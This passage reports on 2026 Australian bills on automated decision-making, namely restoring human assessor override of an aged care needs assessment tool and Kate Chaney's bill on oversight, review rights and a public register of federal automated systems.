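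The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would let a qualified assessor overturn the assessment tool's result if it underestimates someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could request a backdated reassessment. Because people would have to request it themselves, those who never realised that the tool had underestimated their needs or priority would miss out.

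Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill on 2 July. The governing Labor party opposed it and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which must also approve it. The bill had evidently not become law by 26 November, when Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee was still recommending an override. The government prefers a narrower review route for exceptional cases, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

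The Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, which independent MP Kate Chaney introduced on 7 September, would set rules for the whole federal government. It would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to a fast review, according to Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Ombudsman would oversee a public register of automated systems, which would help fill the gaps that the Australian disclosure review found.

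The bill does not appear to have advanced since then, and private members' bills in Australia rarely pass without government support. In July the government announced its own framework, led by the Attorney-General, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). But when Chaney's bill appeared, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that there was still no commitment to specific safeguards, three years after the Royal Commission recommended them.
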